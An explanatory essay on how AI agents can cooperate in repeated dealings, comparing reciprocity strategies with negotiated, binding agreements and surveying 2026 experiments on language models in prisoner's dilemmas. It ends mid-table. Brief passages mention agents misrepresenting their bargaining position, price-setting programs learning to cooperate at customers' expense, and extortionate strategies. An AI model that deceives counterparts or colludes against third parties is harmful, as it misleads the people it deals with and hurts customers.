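# Reciprocity and explicit negotiation as ways for AI agents to cooperate in repeated interaction

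## Repeated dealings between AI agents, and two ways to cooperate in them

Researchers who study cooperation between AI agents ask how programs acting for different people or firms can reach outcomes that suit everyone involved, even though each program could often do better by taking advantage of the others. Most of these programs are language-model agents, in which a large language model plans a step towards a goal, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model observes the result and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

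Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent and a parts supplier's sales agent trade every Monday. Each week the supplier's agent can book next-day delivery or the cheapest slow freight, and the buyer's agent can pay on arrival or sixty days later. Next-day delivery is worth more to the buyer than it costs the supplier, and prompt payment is worth more to the supplier, which is short of cash, than it costs the buyer. Both firms therefore do better with fast delivery and prompt payment than with neither.

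The agents might cooperate without discussing it. The supplier's agent sends the first crate by fast freight, the buyer's agent pays on arrival, and each continues as long as the other did its part the week before. If the buyer's agent pays late in week nine, the supplier's agent uses slow freight in week ten. This is reciprocity, in which each agent bases its actions on how the same counterpart acted earlier. Alternatively, the agents might negotiate explicitly by exchanging messages before the first shipment. The supplier's agent offers next-day delivery in return for payment within two days, the buyer's agent asks for ten, and they settle on five. Until something went wrong, an auditor with only the delivery records and bank statements could hardly tell which method the agents had used.

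### One meeting and many

Game theorists model the weekly choice as a prisoner's dilemma. An agent cooperates when it takes the action that is worse for itself but leaves everyone better off if everyone takes it, and defects when it takes the action that is better for itself. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, uses the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is the buyer's payoff and the second is the supplier's.

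| | Supplier's agent cooperates | Supplier's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Buyer's agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In these numbers, each side starts with 1 unit, and an agent that cooperates gives up 1 unit while its counterpart gains 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) has an everyday version in which two people each own a cap and would rather have the other's. If a cap is worth 1 to its owner and 2 to the other person, they each have 2 after a swap and 1 without one. If only one of them gives up a cap, that person has 0 and the other has 3.

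In a single meeting, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. By defecting, the buyer's agent gets 3 instead of 2 if the supplier's agent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the supplier's agent defects. The supplier's agent faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. This argument doesn't depend on distrust, since even an agent that is certain the other will cooperate gains by defecting. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could defect and get 3.

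Current models behave much as the theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues tested six of them on four social dilemmas, including this one. In the unmodified single-shot games, every model defected throughout, regardless of its size or whether it reasoned step by step before answering. These are abstract games, and a purchasing agent with a detailed brief might act differently, but the result gives little reason to count on models to cooperate when they would gain more by defecting.

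Now suppose that after each week the two agents meet again with probability δ (delta), the continuation probability. They can then expect δ/(1 − δ) further meetings, or one when δ is 0.5 and nine when δ is 0.9. The payoffs within each week are the same as before, but this week's action can now affect next week's response. Suppose that each agent cooperates until the other defects, then never cooperates again. An agent that defects gets 3 instead of 2 that week, a gain of 1, but gets 1 instead of 2 at every later meeting, a loss of 1 each time. An agent gains overall by defecting only if it can expect fewer than one further meeting, that is, if δ is below 0.5.

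The mathematician John Nash had the main elements of this reasoning by the early 1950s. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the Rand Corporation, had persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row, and the players did not settle into constant defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash's comments on the experiment distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games of indefinite length, and noted that an indefinite game amounts to one with a fixed chance of ending after each round. A known last round removes the reason to cooperate. Both players defect in that round because nothing follows it. Cooperating in the round before therefore can't secure cooperation in the last, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A supply contract with a published final delivery date has this weakness,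 at least between agents that reason that far ahead.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. Two agents that defect every week are also in equilibrium, however high δ is, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. The argument also assumes that the same parties keep meeting. If partners change from week to week, reputation can create some of the same pressure to cooperate, provided agents base their actions on how a counterpart treated others.

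### Choosing an arrangement and keeping to it

Each agent has only one way to cooperate in the payoff table, while real trading partners have many. Even with these four cells, the agents could follow different schedules. Suppose the supplier's agent always delivers fast, while the buyer's agent pays promptly three weeks in four and late in the fourth. Over the cycle, the buyer averages 2.25 a week and the supplier 1.5. Both do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, but the supplier would prefer the even arrangement at 2 each, or the mirror image in which its own agent defects every fourth week. At a δ of 0.8, the threat to stop cooperating for good can sustain any of these schedules, so it doesn't determine which one the agents should adopt.

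Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, made this point about states, which have no government above them to enforce a treaty. He followed Nash and the economist Thomas Schelling in defining a bargaining problem as a situation with several self-enforcing agreements that all parties prefer to no agreement but rank differently. Almost any treaty on arms or trade starts with such a problem, because negotiators could write it in many ways. The question of why anyone would keep to the treaty arises only after they have chosen a text. Fearon complained that scholars of international relations had been using the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a model of bargaining, when it is a model of enforcement that shows how the parties can sustain a particular deal despite the temptation to cheat. In his own model, the parties first hold out against each other over the terms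 and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under whatever terms they reach.

The distinction applies readily to software agents, since it requires only parties with partly opposed interests and a temptation to renege. Reciprocity mainly helps with enforcement. An agent that pays late when freight is slow gives its counterpart a reason to deliver on time, but does not establish whether payment on day four counts as late. Negotiation is mainly a way of choosing terms. The agents that agreed on five days know exactly what counts as late, but their messages have not yet given either of them a reason to comply.

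This division is only approximate. Two reciprocating agents may arrive at a schedule by trial and error, and negotiators can write penalties into their terms. The two problems are also linked. In Fearon's model, a longer expected future makes a deal easier to enforce, but it also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, since it will live with them for longer.

How much agents can achieve by talking depends on what enforces their promises. A message is cheap talk if sending it does not itself change anyone's payoffs and it binds nobody. If the buyer's agent promises payment on arrival for one last crate, the payoffs in the table stay the same, and defection is still more profitable. Cheap talk can still help two agents choose among several arrangements that both would be willing to keep. Reid and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an agent that misrepresents its bargaining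 position to secure a deal.

A commitment, by contrast, restricts one's own later choices, and is credible if others have good reason to expect the restriction to hold. An agreement is binding if something other than the parties' goodwill executes its terms or penalises a breach. This might be a court, a platform operator or a program that holds the money. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party keeps it only because it would lose more in future dealings by breaking it than it would gain now, as in the calculation with δ above.

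Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a small working example of binding agreement. In the technology firm's demonstration, a consumer's personal agent bargains with a hotel's agent for a room. The language models find each other and handle the conversation, but ordinary fixed code handles the binding part. The buyer's side sets a mandate, the seller's side submits a sealed bid, and the code works out whether a deal is possible within those limits. The consumer must then approve the deal before any settlement. Outside a closed system like this, an enforcer first has to find out what the parties agreed. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) presents written contracts as a solution, because they give the agents an external record that all of them can sign off on and from which an authority can know when and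 how to step in.

An agent that agrees to something may also not have had the authority to do so. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* points to the French legal concept of a *mandat*, under which one person empowers another to act in their name within set limits. But an AI agent is not a person, and there is little law on agents that buy and sell. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in April 2026 that the relevant policy and legal frameworks "simply don't exist yet". According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times, the company has since been consulting law firms about "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. One option under consideration is to give each agent a digitally signed document that verifies its user's instructions and the rules it must follow.

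### Where agents already deal with one another

Supplier negotiation is the most established commercial use. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes the resulting contracts as real and their terms as binding. Pactum (2026), which sells such agents, has more than 50 of the world's largest enterprises as users by its own count, and names AstraZeneca as a customer.

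These deployments are good evidence that companies will let software agree terms on their behalf, but weaker evidence about agents dealing with other agents, because the supplier's side has often been a person. An older FOX Business report, *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, mentions that roughly 75% of suppliers preferred Walmart's chatbot to a human negotiator, which implies that people were negotiating for those suppliers.

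Reid and colleagues found something similar when they consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026. Few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Those that let agents face the public mostly confined them to narrow, high-volume work such as processing documents or answering customer queries. When one agent passed a task to another, it was usually in a single hand-off with no back-and-forth. Consumers' own agents had begun to use these services. In November 2026, a single transaction was still enough to make conference news. *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку* (Осипов, 2026) reported the announcement of Russia's first cross-border deal between two AI agents, one Russian and one Indian.

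Dealings with an agent on each side are easier to find in experiments. Examples include Anthropic's Project Deal, in which agents traded employees' belongings, a negotiation competition run from MIT, and a book exchange whose results Anthropic published in September 2026. In the book exchange, agents swapped books on behalf of 201 employees in six offices. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to make sure everyone left with a book. Clubic reports that the more considerate agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, but the ruthless ones finished only 0.02 points ahead on the experiment's score. The exchange was closer to a one-off market than to repeated trading between the same parties, so it offers little evidence on what the prospect of future dealings can enforce.

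Two experimental markets are closer to the example of the buyer and supplier who meet every Monday. *Diagon* (2026) sets up a labour market in which AI agents buy and sell work, and follows their trading relationships as transaction histories build up. One variant deactivates three agents every three rounds to test whether the market still produces good work when agents cannot expect to stay long, which amounts to lowering δ. *BazaarBench* (2026) has language-model buyers and sellers trade repeatedly in a market where a commitment made in one trade can affect another. It checks what they claim and do against records of who owns each item, its condition and what its owner has already promised.

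### Three positions

Designers and researchers can take three positions on how such agents should cooperate. The first is that agents should rely on reciprocity, where each responds to how the other has behaved and the prospect of meeting again keeps both cooperating without stated terms. The second is that they should make binding agreements, where they state their terms and an outside party or mechanism carries them out or penalises a breach. The third is that they should negotiate explicit terms and rely on the value of their future dealings to give each side a reason to keep them.

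## The case for reciprocity

To practise reciprocity, the supplier's agent has to know when past payments arrived and recognise the buyer's agent from one week to the next, which it can't do if the buyer's agent returns under a new name. It needs little else. The two agents don't need a shared language or contract format, or a court or platform to enforce their agreements. They also don't have to believe what the other says, because each responds to a payment or a delivery that has already happened. This makes reciprocity suitable for agents that different firms have built on different models, especially if some of them make convincing promises they won't keep.

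Animals can meet these requirements. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers described the conditions under which evolution would favour helping another animal that might later help in return. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) summarises his conditions as repeated interaction, recognition of individuals, and payoffs that make mutual cooperation better than mutual defection.

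Very simple programs can manage it as well. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, ran repeated prisoner's dilemmas between Q-learning programs, which find out by trial and error which action pays best after each recent outcome. The programs could not send messages. They learned to cooperate only in versions of the game where cooperation was an equilibrium, and they cooperated more as the future counted for more. (Programs that set prices can learn the same thing at their customers' expense.)

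### How much future it takes

Suppose the supplier's agent answers a single late payment by using slow freight for good, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. The buyer can then expect a total of 2/(1 − δ) if its agent keeps cooperating and 3 + δ/(1 − δ) if it defects. Comparing the two totals gives the same threshold as before, in a form that works for other payoffs too:

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

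The numerator is the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator instead of cooperating. The denominator is the gap between the payoff for defecting on a cooperator and the payoff when both defect. At a δ of 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting 7, because the buyer's agent gains 1 this week by defecting but can expect to lose 4 in later weeks. A bigger temptation raises the threshold, so if paying late to a supplier that delivers fast were worth 3.5 instead of 3, δ would have to be at least 0.6.

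This condition must hold for each agent's own estimate of δ. If the buyer's firm has privately decided to change suppliers next month, the threat of slow freight will do little to deter its agent, whatever the supplier's agent believes. Nor can the supplier's agent make a harsher threat, since an agent can always secure 1 a week by defecting. So if δ is below 1/2, no form of reciprocity can keep two self-interested agents cooperating every week.

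### Tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments

The supplier's agent does not need to retaliate permanently. Tit-for-tat cooperates at the first meeting and then copies the counterpart's previous move. An agent that defects against it once and then returns to cooperating gets 3 and then 0 instead of 2 and 2, so it gains 1 in the first week and loses 2 in the second. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat deters defection at the same δ of 1/2 as permanent retaliation, and its punishment can end after a week.

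However, an agent may not want to carry out this threat. Kasberger and colleagues note that two tit-for-tat players are generally not in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each side would still want to carry out its threats when the time came. Suppose both agents use tit-for-tat and the buyer's agent has just paid late once. If the supplier's agent retaliates, the two will take turns defecting, which is worth about 8.3 to the supplier at a δ of 0.8. If it lets the late payment pass, they go back to cooperating, which is worth 10. A fixed tit-for-tat program would retaliate anyway, but an agent that weighs its options each week might not, and a counterpart that expected this could pay late without being punished.

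Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each program played every other one, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second 63. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, won both, although it can never outscore its opponent within a match. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it was never the first to defect, it retaliated, it forgave, it wasn't designed to beat its opponent, and it was simple. The surviving Fortran version implements the strategy in one line, which sets the program's move equal to the opponent's last one.

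Axelrod ran the second tournament only once. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original programs working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the runs. A related but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won another 31%, so it might have won the original tournament if the random numbers had been different. The programs were also unusually cooperative, with an average cooperation rate of 75%, because entrants knew which program had won the first tournament and many designed theirs to cooperate with it.

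Tit-for-tat still won roughly 60% to 85% of tournaments when Knight and colleagues added one to four newer strategies to Axelrod's original field, trying every possible combination from a library of 209. It did much worse when they added all 209 at once. Programs trained by machine learning took most of the top places, and the best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came 16th. The highest scorers cooperated with one another and exploited weaker opponents. Axelrod's result therefore holds for populations where most members already reciprocate, but it is poor evidence that tit-for-tat is the best choice for an agent that might meet any kind of opponent.

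### Mistakes and forgiveness

Real dealings also go wrong by accident, as when a bank transfer gets stuck or an agent logs a prompt delivery as late. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents are cooperating when the buyer's agent pays late by mistake. The following week, the supplier's agent retaliates, while the buyer's agent, which has just seen a fast delivery, pays promptly. The week after that, they swap roles. Each agent's payoff now alternates between 3 and 0, averaging 1.5, until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads both to defect.

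If both agents make mistakes at the same small rate, then over a long relationship they spend a quarter of their time in each cell of the payoff table. Each averages (2 + 0 + 3 + 1)/4 = 1.5, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins. A lower error rate delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it. At an error rate of 1% per agent, one of them slips about every 50 weeks. A relationship with a δ of 0.8 lasts five weeks on average, so it will usually end before the first slip. One with a δ of 0.99 lasts 100 weeks on average, so it will probably see at least one. The damage is therefore greatest in long relationships, where the prospect of future dealings ought to do most to sustain cooperation. Grim trigger does even worse, because the first mistake ends cooperation permanently.

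Knight and colleagues saw the effect when they reran the second tournament with a 1% chance of flipping each move. Tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten, and average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program, which has routines for escaping both mutual defection and alternating retaliation, finished ahead of it, in tenth place. Knight and colleagues add that the test is a little unfair to the entrants, many of whom would have allowed for errors if the rules had mentioned them.

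Generous tit-for-tat deals with the problem by sometimes letting a defection pass. It always cooperates after the counterpart cooperates, and it cooperates with probability *q* after the counterpart defects. Any cycle of retaliation then soon dies out. But forgiveness also makes defection cheaper, so *q* can't be too high. An agent that defects on generous tit-for-tat gains 1 now and lowers the chance that its counterpart cooperates next week by 1 − *q*. The counterpart's cooperation is worth 2 to it, so the expected loss is 2δ(1 − *q*). Defecting doesn't pay as long as that loss is at least 1, which means

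*q* ≤ 1 − 1/(2δ).

When the relationship is almost certain to continue, an agent can forgive up to half of all defections. The limit is 0.375 at a δ of 0.8 and zero at a δ of 0.5. The limit of one half can be checked with an agent that defects every week. Against a counterpart with a *q* of 1/2, it gets 3 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 2, which is the same as it would have got by cooperating.

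Generosity recovers nearly all of the payoff lost to errors. With a 1% error rate and a *q* of 1/2, two generous agents average 1.98 each instead of 1.5. Even a *q* of 0.1, the value Payne and Alloui-Cros use in their version, raises the average to about 1.92. When Knight and colleagues combined Axelrod's entrants with those from a later tournament, two generous strategies came first and third, and ordinary tit-for-tat came fourth.

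Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from mistakes differently. An agent using it repeats its last action if that earned one of the two higher payoffs and switches otherwise. After a single mistake, both agents defect for one week, get a low payoff, and return to cooperating. But a counterpart that defects every week gets 3 and 1 in turn, which averages 2, the same as cooperating, and the larger payoff comes first. With these payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift therefore fails to deter constant defection at any δ below 1. It works better where mutual cooperation earns more than the midpoint between 3 and 1.

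### Many arrangements, some of them bad

Strategies such as these show that reciprocity can support full cooperation. The folk theorem describes the other outcomes it can support. For any pair of average payoffs that the two agents can jointly produce and that gives each more than the 1 it can secure by defecting, some equilibrium of the repeated game yields that pair if δ is high enough.

The theorem applies to bad outcomes as well as good ones. Two agents could cooperate only every tenth week, average 1.1 each, and punish any missed turn with permanent defection. If δ is above about 0.93, neither agent gains by departing from this schedule on its own. Or the supplier's agent could deliver fast every week while the buyer's agent pays promptly in only 51 weeks out of 100. The buyer then averages 2.49 and the supplier 1.02. If δ is very close to 1, the supplier's agent still does better by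 accepting this split than by ending the arrangement. Some strategies are designed to extort splits of this kind.

The conditions that make cooperation possible also make many worse arrangements stable, which is the theory's most awkward result for an advocate of reciprocity. For this reason, Kasberger and colleagues treat behaviour in the repeated game as a question for experiment. High cooperation rates in such experiments are also hard to interpret, because they could come from sound reasoning or from habit. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), nobody told the models which round would be the last, so cooperation could be equilibrium play for any model that thought further rounds were likely enough.

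### How language models play

Most experimenters let models play and count how often they cooperate. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, instead asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times, called the actions L and R, and avoided the game's usual wording. They used Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, rather than the buyer and supplier's 3, 2, 1 and 0.

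The models' answers look a lot like reciprocity. Four of the five models always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times out of 50. All five always cooperated after mutual cooperation. When only the other side had defected, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5 always retaliated, while Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated in 13 cases out of 50. The models differed more in what they did after they alone had defected. Claude always went back to cooperating, GPT-5 did so about half the time, and GPT-4o never did, so it was in effect playing grim trigger. Claude's strategy, which defects only in the round after the other side has exploited it, is known as Forgiver. Pal and colleagues then played the five inferred strategies against one another in 15 versions of the game, and Claude's came first in 12.

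Affonso (2026) found less uniform results in a wider survey, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma, mostly over ten rounds. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated after its counterpart cooperated and after its counterpart defected.

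| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The first three models clearly reciprocate. GPT-5 Nano defects whatever its counterpart does, and Llama cooperates slightly more with agents that have just defected against it. A firm also can't assume that a new version will behave like the old one. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, both small OpenAI models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over a few generations of Google's Flash models.

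The gap between the top and bottom rates is less reliable than it looks. GPT-5 Nano played against other models as well as fixed programs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and the other frontier models played only fixed programs, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. The conditional rates in the table are more informative because they account for the opponent's previous move.

Cooperation also depends on how much of the past an agent can see, and seeing more does not always help. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each, and varied how many past rounds the models could see. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 3% to 82% across seven models when they saw no history, and was at least 99% for all seven when they saw one past round. This fits the theory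 well, since an agent needs to see its partner's past moves to reward or punish them.

Liu and colleagues tested the seven models on four games and found that a longer visible history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Such declines were the exception in the prisoner's dilemma, where five of the models cooperated at or very near 100% of the time even with 80 rounds visible. Mistral-7B fell from 97% to 85% as its visible history grew from two rounds to 80, and GPT-OSS-20B fell from 92% to 21%. More of the declines came in the trust game and the public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot.

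The cause seems to be the record's content more than its length. In the trust game, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. This is another form of the problem of mistakes. Tit-for-tat responds only to the previous week, so it can punish a late payment only once, while a language model with 80 weeks of invoices in its prompt can punish the same late payment every week. Designers may therefore get more cooperation by showing an agent less of its past dealings.

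### Reciprocity or a remembered strategy?

A model could open by cooperating and punish defection without working out what cooperation is worth. Its training data probably includes much of the enormous literature on the prisoner's dilemma, and it could be repeating the usual advice. While a relationship has a long future, this hardly matters to the counterpart, because tit-for-tat deters defection equally well whether the model remembered it or worked it out. But when δ falls below the threshold, an agent that acts on the logic of reciprocity should stop cooperating, while one that follows a familiar pattern will keep cooperating and do worse as a result. How models respond to δ is therefore a better test of whether they follow that logic than how they respond to a defection.

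Pal and colleagues ran this test by telling the models that the game would end after each round with a probability of 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Claude and Llama gave the same strategy every time. Llama played grim trigger, which with these payoffs can sustain cooperation down to a δ of exactly 0.5, so it remained an equilibrium at all four settings. Claude's choice of Forgiver is harder to justify, because at a δ of 0.5 an opponent does better by always defecting, which earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds and is worth about 7.3, than by cooperating, which is worth 6. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the expected length of the game fell, as theory predicts, but neither arrived at an equilibrium strategy.

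Payne and Alloui-Cros entered language models in tournaments alongside ten classic strategies and let the more successful entrants multiply between phases. Their payoffs were also Axelrod's, so cooperation needed a δ of at least 0.5, but they tested values well below that.

| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
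| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's behaviour changed on the correct side of the threshold. GPT-4o mini became more cooperative just when cooperation had stopped being beneficial, and the model died out by the third of five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and both models are small and now dated. But the gap at 75% is too wide to be chance.

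Other results are just as divided. Kasberger and colleagues found that the ChatGPT model they tested in 2024 hardly responded to either δ or the payoffs, unlike the people and the Q-learning programs in the same games. By contrast, *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) reports that most models, especially reasoning models, cooperated more as the weight on future payoffs rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.99. The agents in those games also gossiped about one another, so they did not rely on direct experience alone.

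An announced last round is a simpler test, because defecting in it is best whatever the other side does. When Pal and colleagues told the models that a game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last one and the other four models cooperated to the end. In Affonso's data, the newer Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in round nine but never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as a value in itself, but also allows that it may not be applying backward induction. In business, an agent like Gemini 3 Pro is a good partner until it learns the date of the final delivery, while one like Claude may leave the firm it represents open to exploitation on that date.

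The strongest evidence for the sceptics is that cooperation can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. The basic prompt in Pal and colleagues' experiment already stated that a model's reward was its total number of points. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost constantly, although the payoffs were unchanged. A purchasing agent's brief could easily contain a similar instruction. The effect may depend on the rest of the prompt, though, since Payne and Alloui-Cros also told their models to maximise their total score and still saw high cooperation in long games. Whether Llama 3.3 70B reciprocates also seems to depend on the set-up as well as the model. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation. In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in essentially every round once it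 could see some history, but in their trust game it cooperated only about half the time when it could see two or three past rounds. In Affonso's games, it rarely answered cooperation with cooperation.

Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that the models' explanations contain conditional reasoning that affects their choices. They collected a short rationale for each of nearly 32,000 moves and had two other language models classify a tenth of them. In about three-quarters of the rationales, the models considered what kind of opponent they were facing. In many, they also considered how long the game might last, which was related to how they played. When the game had a 25% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of the sampled moves where its rationale mentioned the horizon and 81.6% of those where it didn't. When the chance was 75%, 146 of its 148 rationales mentioned the horizon. Payne and Alloui-Cros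 also argue that memory of the literature can't fully explain the models' choices, because that literature contains little about playing against other language models with an uncertain end.

This counters the claim that models only recite tit-for-tat, at least for Gemini. It is weaker evidence that the written reasoning produces the choice, because some other feature of the situation could produce both. GPT-4o mini's explanations give reason for caution. In one, it noted the 75% chance that the game would end after any round, yet it cooperated to build trust for later rounds.

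Liu and colleagues come closer to a causal test because they changed the models' reasoning and measured the effect on behaviour. They trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game alone. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation rose from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. They chose the examples for their reasoning, not the action taken, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the training may partly have taught the model to cooperate regardless of the reasoning. In a separate comparison, they had models answer without reasoning first. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 7% when it reasoned first, in the game where reasoning lowered its cooperation most. Written reasoning therefore seems to change what models do, but it can reduce cooperation as well as increase it.

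A firm that wants dependable reciprocity can have ordinary software make the decision instead of a language model. Tit-for-tat fits in a line of code, so the software could choose between fast and slow freight while the model reads the invoices and judges whether the buyer kept its side of the deal last week. The model will sometimes judge wrongly, but the firm can measure how often, and the limit on *q* sets how many apparent defections it can safely forgive.

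## The case for negotiated agreements that bind

Many arrangements between two agents can be stable under reciprocity, but reciprocity doesn't determine which one they adopt, and it can't sustain cooperation when the relationship is too short. A binding agreement deals with both problems. The buyer's and supplier's agents can discuss the possible schedules and write down the one they choose. If something enforces that agreement, they can cooperate even in a single meeting or in the last week before a final delivery date.

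Written terms can also cover events that haven't happened yet. Suppose a port strike delays a crate by nine days. Under reciprocity, the buyer's agent has to decide whether to treat the delay as a defection, and the supplier's agent finds out only when the next payment arrives on time or late. Agents that negotiate can agree beforehand that a strike excuses late delivery and that the five days for payment start when the crate arrives.

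### Dividing the gain

In the payoff table the two agents are in identical positions, so an even split is the obvious choice. Most trading partners are less alike. Suppose a buyer and a supplier could make a deal worth 10 in total, and that without it the buyer could earn 2 elsewhere and the supplier 4 (their outside options). Any split that gives the buyer between 2 and 6 leaves neither firm worse off than having no deal, but within that range the buyer prefers a higher number and the supplier a lower one.

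In 1950 Nash proposed a rule for such cases. It selects the split that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options. If the buyer receives *x*, the supplier receives 10 − *x*, and the product is

(*x* − 2)(10 − *x* − 4) = (*x* − 2)(6 − *x*).

The product is zero when *x* is 2 or 6 and greatest halfway between, so the buyer gets 4 and the supplier gets 6, a gain of 2 for each. When the parties can divide the money in any way and care only about the amount they get, the rule gives each its outside option and splits the rest equally. Here the rest is 10 − 2 − 4 = 4.

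Nash derived the rule from four assumptions:

- The parties leave no possible gain unused.
- Parties in identical positions get identical results.
- The result doesn't depend on the units in which each party measures its payoff.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change what they choose.

The assumption about units means that a party's need doesn't affect the result. If the buyer is close to bankruptcy and each unit matters ten times as much to it, the product is ten times larger at every split, so the maximum is still at 4. The last assumption is the most disputed. It implies that a law capping the buyer's share at 5 would leave the result at 4, although one might expect the buyer to do worse once its best outcomes were illegal.

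The rule also assumes that both sides know the outside options and that something will enforce the split. The supplier's agent has a reason to exaggerate its outside option, because it would get 7 instead of 6 if it could convince the buyer's agent that it had an offer worth 6 elsewhere.

Agents could instead fix a default division for cases where they reach no explicit agreement, as Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) suggest in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*. They mention dividing the gain equally, which would leave the parties with 4 and 6 here, or in proportion to what each would have had anyway, which would leave them with about 3.3 and 6.7. Either default would prevent a deadlock, but the parties would still have to agree on which to use.

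Payments also allow some deals that reciprocity can't support, however long the relationship lasts. Tewolde and colleagues give an example that fits a supplier choosing between two jobs. One job is worth 10 to the buyer and nothing to the supplier, and the other earns the supplier 1 from someone else. The buyer has no way to return the favour, so the supplier takes the other job every time. If the buyer makes a binding promise to pay 5 for the first job, both end up with 5. Under Nash's rule, the price would be slightly higher, at 5.5, because the supplier has the better outside option.

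### How a contract or a mediator changes the dilemma

A contract can change the weekly dilemma by attaching a payment to each outcome. Suppose the agents agree that if only one of them defects, the defector must pay the other an amount *p*. An agent facing a cooperator then gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *p* by defecting. An agent facing a defector gets *p* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If *p* is more than 1, cooperating is better in both cases. With a *p* of 1.5, the payoffs are:

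| | Supplier's agent cooperates | Supplier's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Buyer's agent defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Neither agent now has to trust the other or expect to meet it again. If both cooperate, neither pays the penalty. The calculation depends on enforcement being certain. If the enforcer detected only half of all defections, the average payment would be half of *p*, so *p* would have to be more than 2.

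A mediator can achieve a similar result without transferring money. It is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates its choice, following a rule that everyone can read in advance. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. The buyer's payoffs are as follows.

| | Supplier's agent delegates | Supplier's agent cooperates by itself | Supplier's agent defects by itself |
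|---|---|---|---|
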